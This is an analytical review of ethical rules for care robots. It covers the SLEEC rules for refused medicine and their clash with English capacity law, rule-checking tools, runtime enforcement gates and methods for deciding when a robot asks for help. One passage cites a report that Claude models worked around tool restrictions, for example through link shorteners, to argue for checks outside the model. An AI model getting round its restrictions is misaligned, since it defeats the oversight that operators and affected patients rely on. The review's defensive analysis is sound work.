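Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. They are right about a refused dose, since the dose goes untaken while the robot waits. But the robot can call a nurse while it waits, which is much better than waiting silently and doesn't require knowing which ethicist is right.

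*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a critique of the Andersons' work, makes the more radical objection that a machine may eventually need only one duty, to bring about a good enough level of expected welfare. It rejects a duty always to defer to human judgment, because people are prejudiced. Its account of the reminder robot also adds up the scores for each duty, a method that would fail in the antibiotic case. Human prejudice is a good reason to check on the people who receive these calls, but it does not give a machine authority over anyone's treatment.

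After training ends, the robot's decisions still depend on inputs that people choose. A doctor who enters "considerable harm" for one tablet and "no harm" for another has largely determined when the robot will call. Rules that people write by hand have the same weakness, but it is easier to see in them.

### The decision ladder

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, consider a hypothetical home robot that reminds people to take their medicine and can also administer it. A person refuses a dose, so respecting their autonomy conflicts with preventing harm. Under the paper's approach, people decide beforehand how to resolve this conflict, and the robot carries out their decision.

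They map this conflict on a decision ladder, a diagram that researchers use to study how skilled people make decisions at work. It is read up the left side, from the first signal to an understanding of the situation, then across the top, where somebody weighs the options, and down the right side to the action. For a refused dose, the steps are roughly these:

1. A timer goes off, and the robot tells the woman that her medicine is due.
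2. She refuses, and the robot registers that what is happening differs from what should happen.
3. The robot diagnoses the situation by looking up whether the medicine is critical to her health and how soon she needs it.
4. At the top of the ladder, people predict the consequences of each option and decide whether preventing harm or respecting autonomy comes first.
5. Their choice sets a target for each diagnosis, such as "taken now" or "not given today".
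6. The robot selects the tasks that lead to the target and carries them out.

The division of labour is based on three levels of human performance that Jens Rasmussen distinguished in 1983. At the skill level, people act automatically, as a practised driver does when braking. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored rule. At the knowledge level, no stored rule is enough, so they have to think about goals and consequences. Townsend and colleagues assign the first two levels to the robot. Its timer works at the skill level, and it works at the rule level when it looks up a medicine's urgency and applies the matching rule. Step 4 is knowledge-level work, which they reserve for people.

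Language models can now compare options and predict consequences quite well, so one of their reasons, that machines cannot yet do knowledge-level processing, has quickly become outdated. The stronger reason is that skill at weighing options, like confidence, does not give a machine authority.

The people in step 4 are what Townsend and colleagues call stakeholders, such as health practitioners, carers and patients. They should choose a rule from behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know whether they would be the nurse, the daughter or the person refusing the tablet. They should not simply count the points for and against, because one consideration can change the importance of another. In the scores for the antibiotic case, for example, the danger to the man's life counts for less once it is clear that his decision is fully his own.

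No stakeholders helped write the four rules that follow. Townsend and colleagues present them as an illustration, do not claim they are morally correct, and leave interviews to future work. When they later say who the stakeholders would be, they list doctors, nurses and carers but not patients. Leaving out patients would matter in practice, because staff and relatives in Zhong and Schmiedel's interviews asked for persuasion after a refusal, but residents did not.

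### Four rules for a refused medicine

Each rule has the form "when A, then B, unless C". The "unless" part, called the defeater, states when the rule gives way to another response. A programmer could write this as "if A and not C, then B". Townsend and colleagues chose "unless" on the advice of lawyers, ethicists and others, partly because it makes rules with several exceptions easier to read. They warn that people using the method may still miss some exceptions.

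| Rule | Refused medicine | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, high urgency | Gives the medicine and calls support immediately |
| 2 | Critical, moderate or low urgency | Stands off for two hours, then gives the medicine and calls support |
| 3 | Not critical | Does not give the medicine, and counts consecutive refusals |
| 4 | Not critical, refused ten times | Calls support and resets the counter |

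The examples are insulin and an asthma inhaler for Rule 1, an antibiotic for Rule 2 and a vitamin tablet for Rule 3. Rules 2 and 4 are exceptions, or "defeaters", to Rules 1 and 3 respectively, so each pair becomes one formal rule.

The formal versions use SLEEC, a small language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. A rule starts from an event, which is something that happens or something the robot does. It can also refer to measures, which are facts the robot must be able to obtain. A measure can be true or false, a number, or a position on a scale such as low, medium and high. The required response follows "then", often with a time limit. The word "unless" introduces a condition under which another response replaces it.

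The rule for critical medicines reads as follows, one part at a time:

| Rule 1 and 2 in SLEEC | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `when ConflictIdentified and medicationIsCritical` | When someone refuses a medicine that is critical to their health, |
| `then AdministerMedicationAndCallSupport within 1 min` | give it to them and call support within a minute, |
| `unless urgency<medium` | unless the urgency is lower than medium, |
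| `then AdministerMedicationAndCallSupport within 2 h` | in which case do both within two hours. |

The rule for other medicines has the same shape:

| Rule 3 and 4 in SLEEC | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `when ConflictIdentified and not medicationIsCritical` | When someone refuses a medicine that is not critical, |
| `then IncrementNumberOfRefusals` | add one to the count of refusals, |
| `unless numberOfAttempts>=10` | unless the count has already reached ten, |
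| `then CallSupportAndResetCounter` | in which case call support and set the count back to zero. |

### Where the code departs from the prose

A robot that followed the code would behave differently from one that followed the prose.

| Refused medicine | Robot following the prose | Robot following the code |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Gives it and calls support immediately | Does the same, within a minute |
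| Critical, medium urgency | Waits two hours, then gives it and calls | Gives it and calls within a minute |
| Critical, low urgency | Waits two hours, then gives it and calls | Gives it and calls at any time in the next two hours |
| Not critical | Does not give it, and counts the refusal | Counts the refusal, and may still give it |
| Not critical, refused repeatedly | Calls support at ten consecutive refusals | Calls support at the eleventh refusal, consecutive or not |

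The most serious difference between the prose and the code concerns medium urgency. In the prose, the two-hour rule covers medicines of moderate or low urgency. In the code, the exception applies only when urgency is below medium, which on a scale of low, medium and high means only low. Suppose a care team rates an antibiotic as medium. A woman who refuses it should have two hours to change her mind, talk to someone or feel less sick, but the robot would try to give it to her within a minute. Replacing `urgency<medium` with `urgency<high` corrects this.

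That correction leaves another mistake in place. "Within 2 h" sets only a deadline, so a robot that gives the medicine after ten seconds complies. The prose of Rule 2 requires a pause, which needs an earliest time as well as a latest one. Townsend and colleagues may not have decided which they want, because their description of the ladder allows the robot to try again at any point in the two hours. That description also requires the robot to give the medicine *or* call for backup, whereas the code requires both.

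For medicines that are not critical, the code drops the instruction to leave the person alone. It requires the robot to count the refusal but does not forbid it to give the medicine. SLEEC rules supplement a robot's ordinary instructions, so a robot told to give a vitamin tablet every morning at eight could count the refusal, give the tablet anyway, and still comply with the rule.

The counter has smaller faults. If it starts at zero and the robot checks it before adding the latest refusal, the tenth refusal brings it to ten and only the eleventh triggers a call. For a daily tablet, this delays the call by only one day. A more serious fault is that the count never returns to zero when the person takes a dose. The prose refers to consecutive refusals, but under the code someone who skips a vitamin about once a month would also trigger a call within a year. The code also adds to a number of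 *refusals* and then tests a number of *attempts*, without stating that they are the same number.

These errors are easy to make, but a reader can find them all by trying one example of each kind of medicine. Software that checks rules for conflicts would probably miss several, because a rule can be consistent with all the others and still differ from what its authors meant. A care provider should therefore ask for a table like the one above before accepting any set of rules, and ask a nurse and a patient to read it.

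### Rule 1 and the right to refuse treatment

Correcting the code would not correct Rule 1, which has the robot give a critical medicine to someone who has just refused it. "Administer" could mean offering the medicine again or helping the person take it, but in Rule 1 it evidently means overriding the refusal, because Townsend and colleagues contrast it with the other branch of the ladder, in which the robot respects the refusal and does not administer.

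In England and Wales, an adult who has the mental capacity to make the decision may refuse medical treatment for any reason or none, even if death is the likely result. The main exception is treatment for mental disorder under the Mental Health Act 1983. A medicine's importance or urgency does not create another exception. A nurse who did what Rule 1 requires to a patient with capacity would be acting unlawfully, and giving the task to a robot would probably not make it lawful.

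The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out how to determine whether someone can make a particular decision at the time it arises. It presumes that they can. Others must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, which is the basis of supported decision-making, and may not treat someone as incapable merely because the decision is unwise. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. A diagnosis of dementia is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity, since a person who cannot manage their savings may still be able to decide to refuse a tablet that makes them dizzy.

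Rule 1 depends on whether the medicine is critical and how urgent it is, neither of which shows whether the person has the capacity to refuse it. The robot would treat a man delirious with fever the same way as a woman who understands exactly what her insulin is for. MedEthEx at least separated fully autonomous refusals from others, and it ruled out force in both cases. Townsend and colleagues recognise that real situations may require assessing the person's emotional or cognitive state, but their rules include no measure of it.

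A lack of capacity would not justify the rule either. Anyone who acts for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests, which includes considering the person's wishes and feelings, consulting those close to them where practicable, and looking for a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose. The Act protects carers from liability if they have taken reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity, and reasonably believe that the person does lack it and that the treatment is in the person's best interests. If carers use restraint, they must also reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm, and it must be proportionate. Under Rule 1, nobody forms these beliefs. The rule also doesn't check whether the person has made a valid advance decision to refuse the medicine or given someone a lasting power of attorney for health decisions.

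A robot instructed to give a medicine, with no limits on how, could also hide it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) says in its guidance on medicines in care homes that staff should not give medicine covertly to a resident who has capacity. If a resident lacks capacity, NICE expects an assessment of capacity and a best-interests meeting that includes the prescriber, a pharmacist, care home staff and a relative or advocate. Staff should then record the reasons and the plan, and review them regularly. A robot that stirred a crushed tablet into someone's yoghurt to meet a one-minute deadline would skip all of these steps.

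Rule 1 also faces a medical objection, because people sometimes refuse a dose for a good reason that the robot doesn't know. A woman who has not eaten, for example, is right to refuse her mealtime insulin, since without food it can push her blood sugar dangerously low. If the robot calls support at the same time as it gives the dose, somebody who understands this will become involved only after the injection. Rule 1 also cannot work for the inhaler, one of its own examples, because an inhaler does little for someone who will not breathe in.

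The law differs elsewhere, including in Scotland, so a provider needs local advice. But a rule that overrides refusals without a check of the person's capacity to decide would be hard to defend wherever competent adults have the right to refuse treatment.

### A redraft of Rule 1

Part of the problem is that `AdministerMedicationAndCallSupport` joins two actions that should be separate, so a robot following the code cannot call for help without also giving the medicine. The redraft below, the author's proposal in the style of SLEEC, separates them. Nobody has tested it on a robot.

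```
when DoseAboutToBeGiven and refusalStands
  then not DoseGiven within 1 min

when DoseRefused and medicationIsCritical
  then ClinicianCalled within 1 min
  unless urgency < high
  then ClinicianCalled within 30 min
```

The first rule forbids the robot from giving any medicine, critical or not, from the moment the person refuses a dose until the same person agrees to take it. The ban lasts one minute at a time and restarts whenever the robot is about to give the medicine. The robot may still offer the dose again, within whatever limit the person has accepted, because the person can still refuse an offer.

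Under the second rule, the refusal of a critical medicine goes to a clinician within a minute if the urgency is high and within half an hour otherwise. Half an hour is a suggestion, and the prescriber should set the time for each medicine. It has to leave the clinician enough time to find out why the person refused before the dose is too late. If the clinician concludes that the person lacks capacity and that giving the medicine is in their best interests, a human carer should give it. The robot takes no further part after the call unless the person changes their mind.

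Under this version, some people will come to harm during the wait, and a few of them will have refused only because they were confused. A robot that cannot reliably recognise confusion should not override everyone to prevent this, and the presumption of capacity favours holding back. If someone stops responding altogether, the robot should call an ambulance and tell the crew what the person refused.

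Under the redraft, a clinician also hears about every refusal of a critical medicine, even if the patient has explained his reasons many times. He should be able to agree a different arrangement with his prescriber, such as a weekly summary. A patient could also agree in advance to more intervention. Hooker and Kim argue that interference does not violate autonomy if the person has given informed consent to it. A woman who knows she becomes muddled when her blood sugar drops could therefore ask the robot to ring her sister at the first refusal. Under English law, however, her earlier agreement to a treatment would not entitle anyone to give it to her if she later refused it while she had capacity.

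For medicines that are not critical, the first rule restores the missing instruction not to give the dose. The count of refusals should return to zero whenever the person takes a dose. Ten refusals in a row are better evidence of a settled choice than a single refusal. Townsend and colleagues suggest that a support team needs to give the medicine at that point, but the message should go to the prescriber, with the question of whether the person still needs the tablet.

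## Checking the rules and enforcing them on the robot

A nurse and a patient can find many of the faults in four rules by reading them. Reading works less well when a robot has dozens of rules and several can apply at once. Software can check the rules for conflicts before anyone uses the robot, and a separate program can enforce them while the robot is working.

### Five stages from principle to robot

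*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process for turning principles such as autonomy into rules that a robot follows. Its example is a prototype home robot from the ALMI project, which is mobile and has an arm. The robot helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and it calls for emergency support after a fall or a fire.

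1. Developers list what the robot can sense and do. A camera that detects falls raises questions of privacy, and a robot that can detect a fall also needs a way to call for help.
2. Users, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others write the rules. For each principle they choose something the robot can check, so that a user's assent to an emergency call, for example, stands in for autonomy.
3. Software checks the rules for faults, which the same people then repair.
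4. Engineers build the rules into the robot, partly through its training data and partly as guardrails that constrain its actions at runtime.
5. Software checks a model of the robot's design against the rules.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the team cannot repair the fault, it should cancel the robot. Calinescu and colleagues regard this as a good outcome because it prevents the use of a robot that would violate people's norms.

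### Four kinds of fault

The third stage checks for four kinds of fault. The insufficiency example below comes from the rules for refused medicine, and the other three examples are invented.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot cannot always obey both of two rules | One rule requires a call to a nurse within a minute of a refusal, and another forbids calls after midnight |
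| Redundancy | A robot that obeys one rule always obeys the other too | One rule requires a call within a minute, and another requires the same call within an hour |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something they should prevent | The robot must count a refused vitamin tablet, but may still give it |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot should do | A ban on entering the bedroom stops the robot from taking medicine to someone who is ill in bed |

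Calinescu and colleagues describe two checkers. One, SLEEC-TK, compares rules two at a time. It translates them into a mathematical notation that counts time in ticks and then searches the possible sequences of events for one in which the robot cannot obey both rules. This finds conflicts and redundancies, including those that depend on timing.

The other checker, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole rule set into logic and can find all four faults. It can catch problems that checking the rules in pairs would miss. Suppose one rule requires a call within four minutes, a second forbids calling in the first two of those minutes, and a third forbids it in the last two. A robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

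LEGOS-SLEEC can find insufficiency and over-restrictiveness only if people list what the robot must never do and what it must remain able to do. It would miss the fault in the vitamin rule unless somebody had listed "giving a refused medicine" as something the robot must never do.

### A fall followed by a smoke alarm

Under its rules, the ALMI robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. When it finds someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes if the person assents; otherwise, it must not call for four minutes.

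Suppose a man falls and tells the robot not to call anyone, and then a smoke alarm sounds. The rule as printed bans the robot from calling for four minutes, but the paper's explanation of the conflict gives the time as three. The calculation here uses four minutes, and assumes that the ban starts when the man falls and still applies at exactly four minutes.

If the alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall, the robot must call by *s* + 2. It cannot obey both rules if that deadline arrives before the bar has ended, which happens when:

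s + 2 ≤ 4, so s ≤ 2

| Alarm sounds after | Robot must call by | Robot may call from | Time in which it can obey both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 2 min | 4 min | None |
| 1 min | 3 min | 4 min | None |
| 2 min | 4 min | 4 min | None |
| 3 min | 5 min | 4 min | 1 minute |
| 4 min | 6 min | 4 min | 2 minutes |

An alarm in the first two minutes after the fall therefore makes it impossible to obey both rules. If the bar lasted three minutes, only an alarm in the first minute would do so. Calinescu and colleagues say the conflict covers any alarm within three minutes, which is too broad, because an alarm more than two minutes after the fall leaves the robot some time to call once the bar ends. But the delay can still be dangerous. If the alarm sounds two and a half minutes after the fall, a robot that obeys both rules has to wait another minute and a half before reporting a possible fire.

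The worst case is an alarm at the moment of the fall, so the ban on calling must last less than two minutes to remove the conflict for every alarm that follows a fall. Calinescu and colleagues shortened the ban to one minute, which always leaves the robot at least a minute to call.

A shorter bar weakens the man's refusal in every fall, including the great majority that involve no smoke, because the rules no longer forbid the robot to call after one minute. It also fails if the alarm comes first and the robot is slow. If the robot has still not called 90 seconds after the alarm, and the man then falls and refuses a call, the robot must call within 30 seconds but is forbidden to call for 60.

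An exception for smoke would solve both problems. The robot would respect the man's refusal for the full four minutes unless a smoke alarm had sounded, when it would call at once. A fire can also endanger neighbours, so his refusal alone should not decide whether the robot calls. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how the robot's guardrails would work. With that priority, there was no need to shorten the four-minute bar on calling.

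### The person who cannot answer

LEGOS-SLEEC finds a different fault in the rule for falls, which is over-restrictive but does not conflict with any other rule here. Someone unconscious on the floor cannot assent, so for four minutes the robot must not call for help, and no rule requires it to call afterwards. A robot that detects falls should be able to get help for someone who does not respond.

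The repaired rule bars the call only if the person is responsive but does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response, so the developers return to the first stage.

A correction to a rule can also be dropped between one stage and the next. Under the guardrail's description, the robot withholds the call unless the person assents or something more urgent applies, with no mention of responsiveness. An engineer who worked from that sentence would reintroduce the fault.

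The fifth stage should catch mistakes of this kind. In the paper's example, engineers design the robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker finds a sequence of events in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. The robot abandons the task after three minutes and calls for help after five, one minute too late, even though the user assents. The engineers can then correct the design before anyone relies on it. However, the check covers a model of the robot, and a real robot could still be late if its camera took two minutes to recognise the fall.

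### Why the check should sit outside the model

Correct rules help only if the robot follows them. A developer can include the rules in the instructions or training of the model that plans the robot's actions, much as Pepper's instructions cover reluctant users. Another method is runtime enforcement, in which a separate program checks the actions the model proposes and can block or replace them.

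A separate program is preferable partly because people can inspect it. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues identify four problems with a single model that both pursues goals and applies norms in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. People cannot see the grounds for its decisions, and its norms may fail in unfamiliar situations. Those affected by a decision have no explicit rule to challenge, and testers have to examine the whole model because they cannot test the norms separately.

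A capable model may also find a way around its restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions instead of stopping, for example by using link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. A gate outside the model can work even if the model does not comply, but it must control every route to the motors.

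In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) prove that no action can bypass their gate if the robot's hardware accepts commands only through it. They also assume that the rules never contradict each other and cover everything the robot can do in every setting where it works. These conditions are hard to meet for a care robot. For instance, a maintenance app that can open the medicine compartment directly would break the hardware condition.

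### How a gate blocks or changes an action

The gate that Qin and colleagues describe can allow an action, modify it, deny it or escalate it to a person. Suppose the planner in a medicine robot proposes to unlock the evening compartment. The gate would allow this if the dose is due and the woman has agreed to take it, and deny it if she has just refused. If the plan is to dispense two tablets but the prescription permits only one, the gate could reduce the number. If nobody knows whether she took her last dose, it should escalate the question.

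In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, Qin and colleagues found that the gate intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Their proof does not rule out the other 3.8%, because a gate can check every action and still approve the wrong one. Two existing types of filter that check actions only in advance intercepted about as many, but neither could detect a violation that began after the robot had started to act. The new system detected 61.3% of those. When conditions changed during an action, a robot without the gate always carried on unsafely, while one with it did so in 22.2% of cases.

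The 61.3% figure says little about real robots, because it mostly reflects a setting in the simulation. The researchers gave the simulated detectors an average sensitivity of about 60%, and their own formula predicts a detection rate close to that. Repeated checks would help if each one had an independent chance of success. A detector with a sensitivity of *s* would catch a continuing violation at least once in *k* checks with this probability:

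1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If each check catches 60% of violations and the misses are independent, three checks would catch about 94%. But a camera that cannot see the tablet in someone's hand will probably miss it all three times.

Detection during an action matters more for a robot that helps someone walk than for a dispenser, which mainly needs a check before it unlocks. The best replacement action also depends on the task. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes software that enforces a keep-out zone for robot arms. If the part of the robot it monitors is inside the zone or within eight centimetres of it, the software replaces the whole proposed action with a command not to move. This command covers the gripper on a single arm, and both arms in a two-armed task. Stopping is sensible when an arm gets too close to someone's face, but it could cause a fall if the robot is helping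 someone stand.

### An enforcer that adds actions

Some rules require the robot to do something, such as alert a nurse, so blocking actions is not enough. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built an enforcer called SLEEC@run.time that also gives the robot new tasks. It works in three steps:

1. A monitor reads data from the robot's sensors and converts them into the conditions used in the rules. A temperature of 26°C or more, for example, becomes "the room is too warm".
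2. The enforcer applies the rules to these conditions and works out what the robot must do.
3. An executor turns each obligation into tasks, which take priority over whatever the robot had planned.

The robot still carries out the tasks with its own software, and it must reach a stable state before it can safely change what it is doing.

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and follow a diet in a rehabilitation centre. They revised the rules after interviewing four researchers in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules. They do not report asking any nurses or patients, who might have judged the rules differently.

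The enforcer was tested on 750 cases with random combinations of conditions, and the response the rules required in each case was worked out in advance. The test program ran on a small wheeled robot and simulated the robot's sensor readings, while the enforcer ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi. The enforcer chose the expected response in every case.

A response took 76.1 milliseconds on average to deliver, and never more than 104. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels about four centimetres in that average time. The delay seems short enough for most care tasks, but the measurement excludes the time a real robot needs to sense a change, reach a stable state and act.

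De Sanctis and colleagues then ran 5,500 cases on 110 artificial rule sets to test whether larger sets would slow the enforcer down. The sets had 10 to 60 rules, each with 2 to 20 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses would roughly quadruple it. For sets the size of those in the research literature, evaluation took about 15 milliseconds or less, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

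The team also demonstrated one of the nine rules on ARI, a humanoid robot. That version did not yet implement time limits, which a rule for refused medicine would need.

### When the enforcer follows a bad rule

The 750 correct responses show that the software applied the rules as its designers had defined them, not that the rules were right. The rule they demonstrated on ARI applies when a patient stops exercising during a training session. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. Three exceptions follow:

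1. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
2. If the robot has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The software applies an exception only if all the earlier ones also apply. Suppose a woman completes her repetitions and then hurts her knee. The first exception does not apply, so the software never checks the third. A minute later the robot shows her the next exercise, and this rule does not make it alert a nurse.

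De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to stop the robot from suspending sessions when a patient only lacks motivation. They also say that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe physical problems. But a nurse who read the rule would probably expect an alert. In the version of SLEEC that Calinescu and colleagues use, any exception that holds displaces the default, so the robot would alert the nurse under the same rule. A provider that moves its rules from one system to another needs to test them again, even if the wording stays the same.

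The mealtime rule has a similar gap. If a patient is in the dreaming stage of sleep and at risk of low blood sugar, the robot must alert a nurse. If the patient has the same risk but is awake and not yet ready to eat, the rule requires only a reminder. An enforcer would not correct this gap, because it would apply the rule as written.

### Separate modules for norms and goals

GRACE, the architecture that Jahn and colleagues propose, divides a decision among three modules. A Moral Module works out which kinds of action are permissible and gives its reasons. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original AI agent, chooses a specific action that serves its goal within those limits. A Guard then checks the action and can block it. A Moral Advisor, which can be a person, a committee or another source of guidance, sits outside the three modules. When the system does something wrong, the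 advisor explains what the system should have done and why, and the Moral Module adds that reason to its rules.

The worked example is a software therapy assistant, not a robot. It starts with one rule to protect private information and another to follow the patient's wishes. When a patient writes that they are going to a park to hurt themselves, the privacy rule stops the assistant from reporting where they are. The Moral Advisor corrects this, and the Moral Module adds a rule that takes priority over privacy and requires the assistant to report a foreseeable risk of harm.

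In the next version of the example, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The rules do not rank the risk of harm against the patient's wishes, so the Moral Module permits either response and the Decision-Making Module chooses. It may consider the actual risk and an intervention's chance of success, but also the effect on its own objective. If it decides to phone for help, the Guard can block a call to any number that does not belong to an emergency service.

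This arrangement leaves the planner to choose between competing values that nobody has ranked, and a routing rule should send that kind of choice to a person. When two duties conflict and no rule ranks them, the Moral Module could permit the robot only to contact a named person. People would still have to decide in advance what the system does if nobody answers.

If someone refuses a dose, the Moral Module might permit the robot to offer it again or call a nurse, but not to give it. The Decision-Making Module could then choose when and how to make the offer, and the Guard would keep the compartment locked. No evidence yet supports using GRACE this way. Jahn and colleagues cite two small proof-of-concept systems, but they are still developing the full version and have not yet evaluated it.

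### Vague conditions such as "highly distressed"

A gate can apply a rule only if the robot can tell whether the rule's conditions hold. Under one SLEEC rule, a nursing-home robot must open the curtains when a resident asks. If she is undressed, the robot must refuse and explain why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it must open them anyway.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this rule into ordinary logic, where "dressed" and "highly distressed" are each either true or false. Standard software can then work out what the robot must do, but the robot must first determine whether the person is dressed and whether they are highly distressed.

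*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, which treats a statement as true to a degree between 0 and 1, to judge whether a resident is dressed. The resident sets the score for each item of clothing herself. In the paper's example, a top counts for 0.4, a skirt or trousers for 0.5 and a nightgown for 0.8, and she counts as dressed at 0.8 or above. A top and skirt together are enough, but a hat and one sock are not. Numbers work well here because they record what she is comfortable wearing in front of an open window.

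For distress, the robot uses her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It works out how well each reading fits categories such as "medium" or "high", and then applies rules that link combinations of readings to low, medium or high distress. These levels have values (*D*) of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The final score is their weighted average:

score = Σ(w × D) / Σw

The weight *w* of each rule is how well its worst-fitting reading matches. In the worked example, the score is 0.635, which is above the 0.6 threshold for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains.

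The result looks more precise than it is. Assadi and Inverardi treat scores above 0.6 as mostly high distress, but if only medium and high rules contribute, the high rules have only 45% of the weight at a score of 0.635. A threshold of 0.65 would have kept the curtains closed. Fuzzy logic handles gradual differences well, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off at which the robot acts, and that choice determines how much distress outweighs her privacy.

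The readings are a bigger problem. For a 40-year-old, the paper's scale counts a heart rate of 90 to 153 beats per minute as medium and as fully high only above 180, which is also the usual estimate of maximum heart rate at that age (220 minus age). The scale therefore seems better suited to hard exercise than to distress. A terrified person lying in bed with a heart rate of 130 would register as medium. Fever could raise a calm person's score, while a resident crying quietly might have normal readings. Assadi and Inverardi illustrated the method with a single case and did not test it on people.

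Better sensors would reduce these errors, but the rule would still only allow the robot to open the curtains or leave them closed. A carer would probably offer her a dressing gown first.

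## Recognising cases the rules did not foresee

Written rules cover only the situations somebody thought of. Suppose a robot brings a woman her evening tablet and she says, "Leave it by the kettle, I'll have it with my tea." Her care provider wrote rules for when she accepts a dose and when she refuses one, but not for when she postpones it. If the robot leaves the tablet, she may forget it, or take it and later ask for another. The robot needs a way to decide whether to do as she says or check with someone first.

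### When a question costs less than a mistake

One method compares two costs. The robot should ask when the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of asking. *Act or Escalate?*, a 2026 paper on software agents that do tasks for people, turns this into a threshold. If *p* is the probability that the agent is right, it should ask when:

p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake)

Suppose a call takes six minutes of a nurse's time, and sorting out a mishandled tablet takes two hours. The confidence threshold for leaving the tablet without calling is 1 − 6/120, or 0.95. If the robot is 90% sure that leaving the tablet is right, leaving it would lose 12 minutes on average, so it should call. If it is 97% sure, the average loss is under four minutes, so it should leave the tablet.

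*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates a rule that Chow published in 1970 for software that may decline to answer. If declining is a fifth as bad as making an error, the software should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. A robot following this rule only needs to determine whether its confidence is above 80%, because it would answer at either 88% or 96%.

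Even that requires calibrated probabilities. A robot that reports 97% confidence in cases where it is right only 85% of the time will skip calls it should make, and each skipped call will lose 18 minutes on average.

The person who answers may also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which concerns junior language-model agents that can pass work to a senior one, includes this in the threshold. When the junior agent has finished its own work, it should escalate if its confidence is below:

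(probability that the senior is right) − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake)

If a nurse who has never met the woman answers such questions correctly 93% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.88, and a robot that is 90% sure would no longer call. That is reasonable for questions of fact, but it is a bad rule for decisions that belong to the nurse, because she keeps her authority even if she is wrong 7% of the time.

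Somebody also has to decide how large each loss is. Two hours of a nurse's time measures the provider's loss but leaves out the woman's annoyance at a phone call about her tea. A provider could assign an enormous loss to acting without permission, which would push the threshold towards 1 and make the robot ask every time. This would amount to a fixed rule, and the robot would still have to recognise when it applies.

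### Conformal prediction and the list of plausible actions

The probabilities that a language model produces are often too unreliable to use directly. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that corrects for this with examples whose right answers are known. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

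1. Developers collect example situations, typically 400. For each one, the language model suggests four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. A person marks the correct option, and the model gives every option a probability.
3. The software calculates a calibration score for each example, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
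4. The developers choose a success rate, such as 85%. The software sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, because 85% of 401 is 341 when rounded up.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.
6. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the 341st score is 0.7. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. If the plastic bowl gets 50% and the metal bowl 35%, it keeps both and asks which one to use. If they get 80% and 10%, it keeps only the plastic bowl and heats it without asking.

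This guarantees that the correct option will be on the list at least 85% of the time, in new situations drawn from the same source as the examples. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off than the one above, so that this holds with 99% confidence for the particular examples collected. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a weaker model produces longer lists and more questions. For a task with several steps, the software scores each example by its least confident step, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence.

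In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. With KnowNo, it asked for help in 67% of trials, though many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. It completed the task in only 76% of trials because it sometimes failed to carry out its plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plan and has an accurate description of its surroundings, and that the person answers correctly.

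For care, the main weakness is that the 85% is an average. If one situation in 20 is a refusal, a robot that gets every refusal wrong and 90% of everything else right would still reach 85.5%. The guarantee is also weakest for unforeseen cases, where it matters most, because they are unlikely to be among the examples. The option "not listed here" helps only if the model gives it enough probability.

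### Later versions

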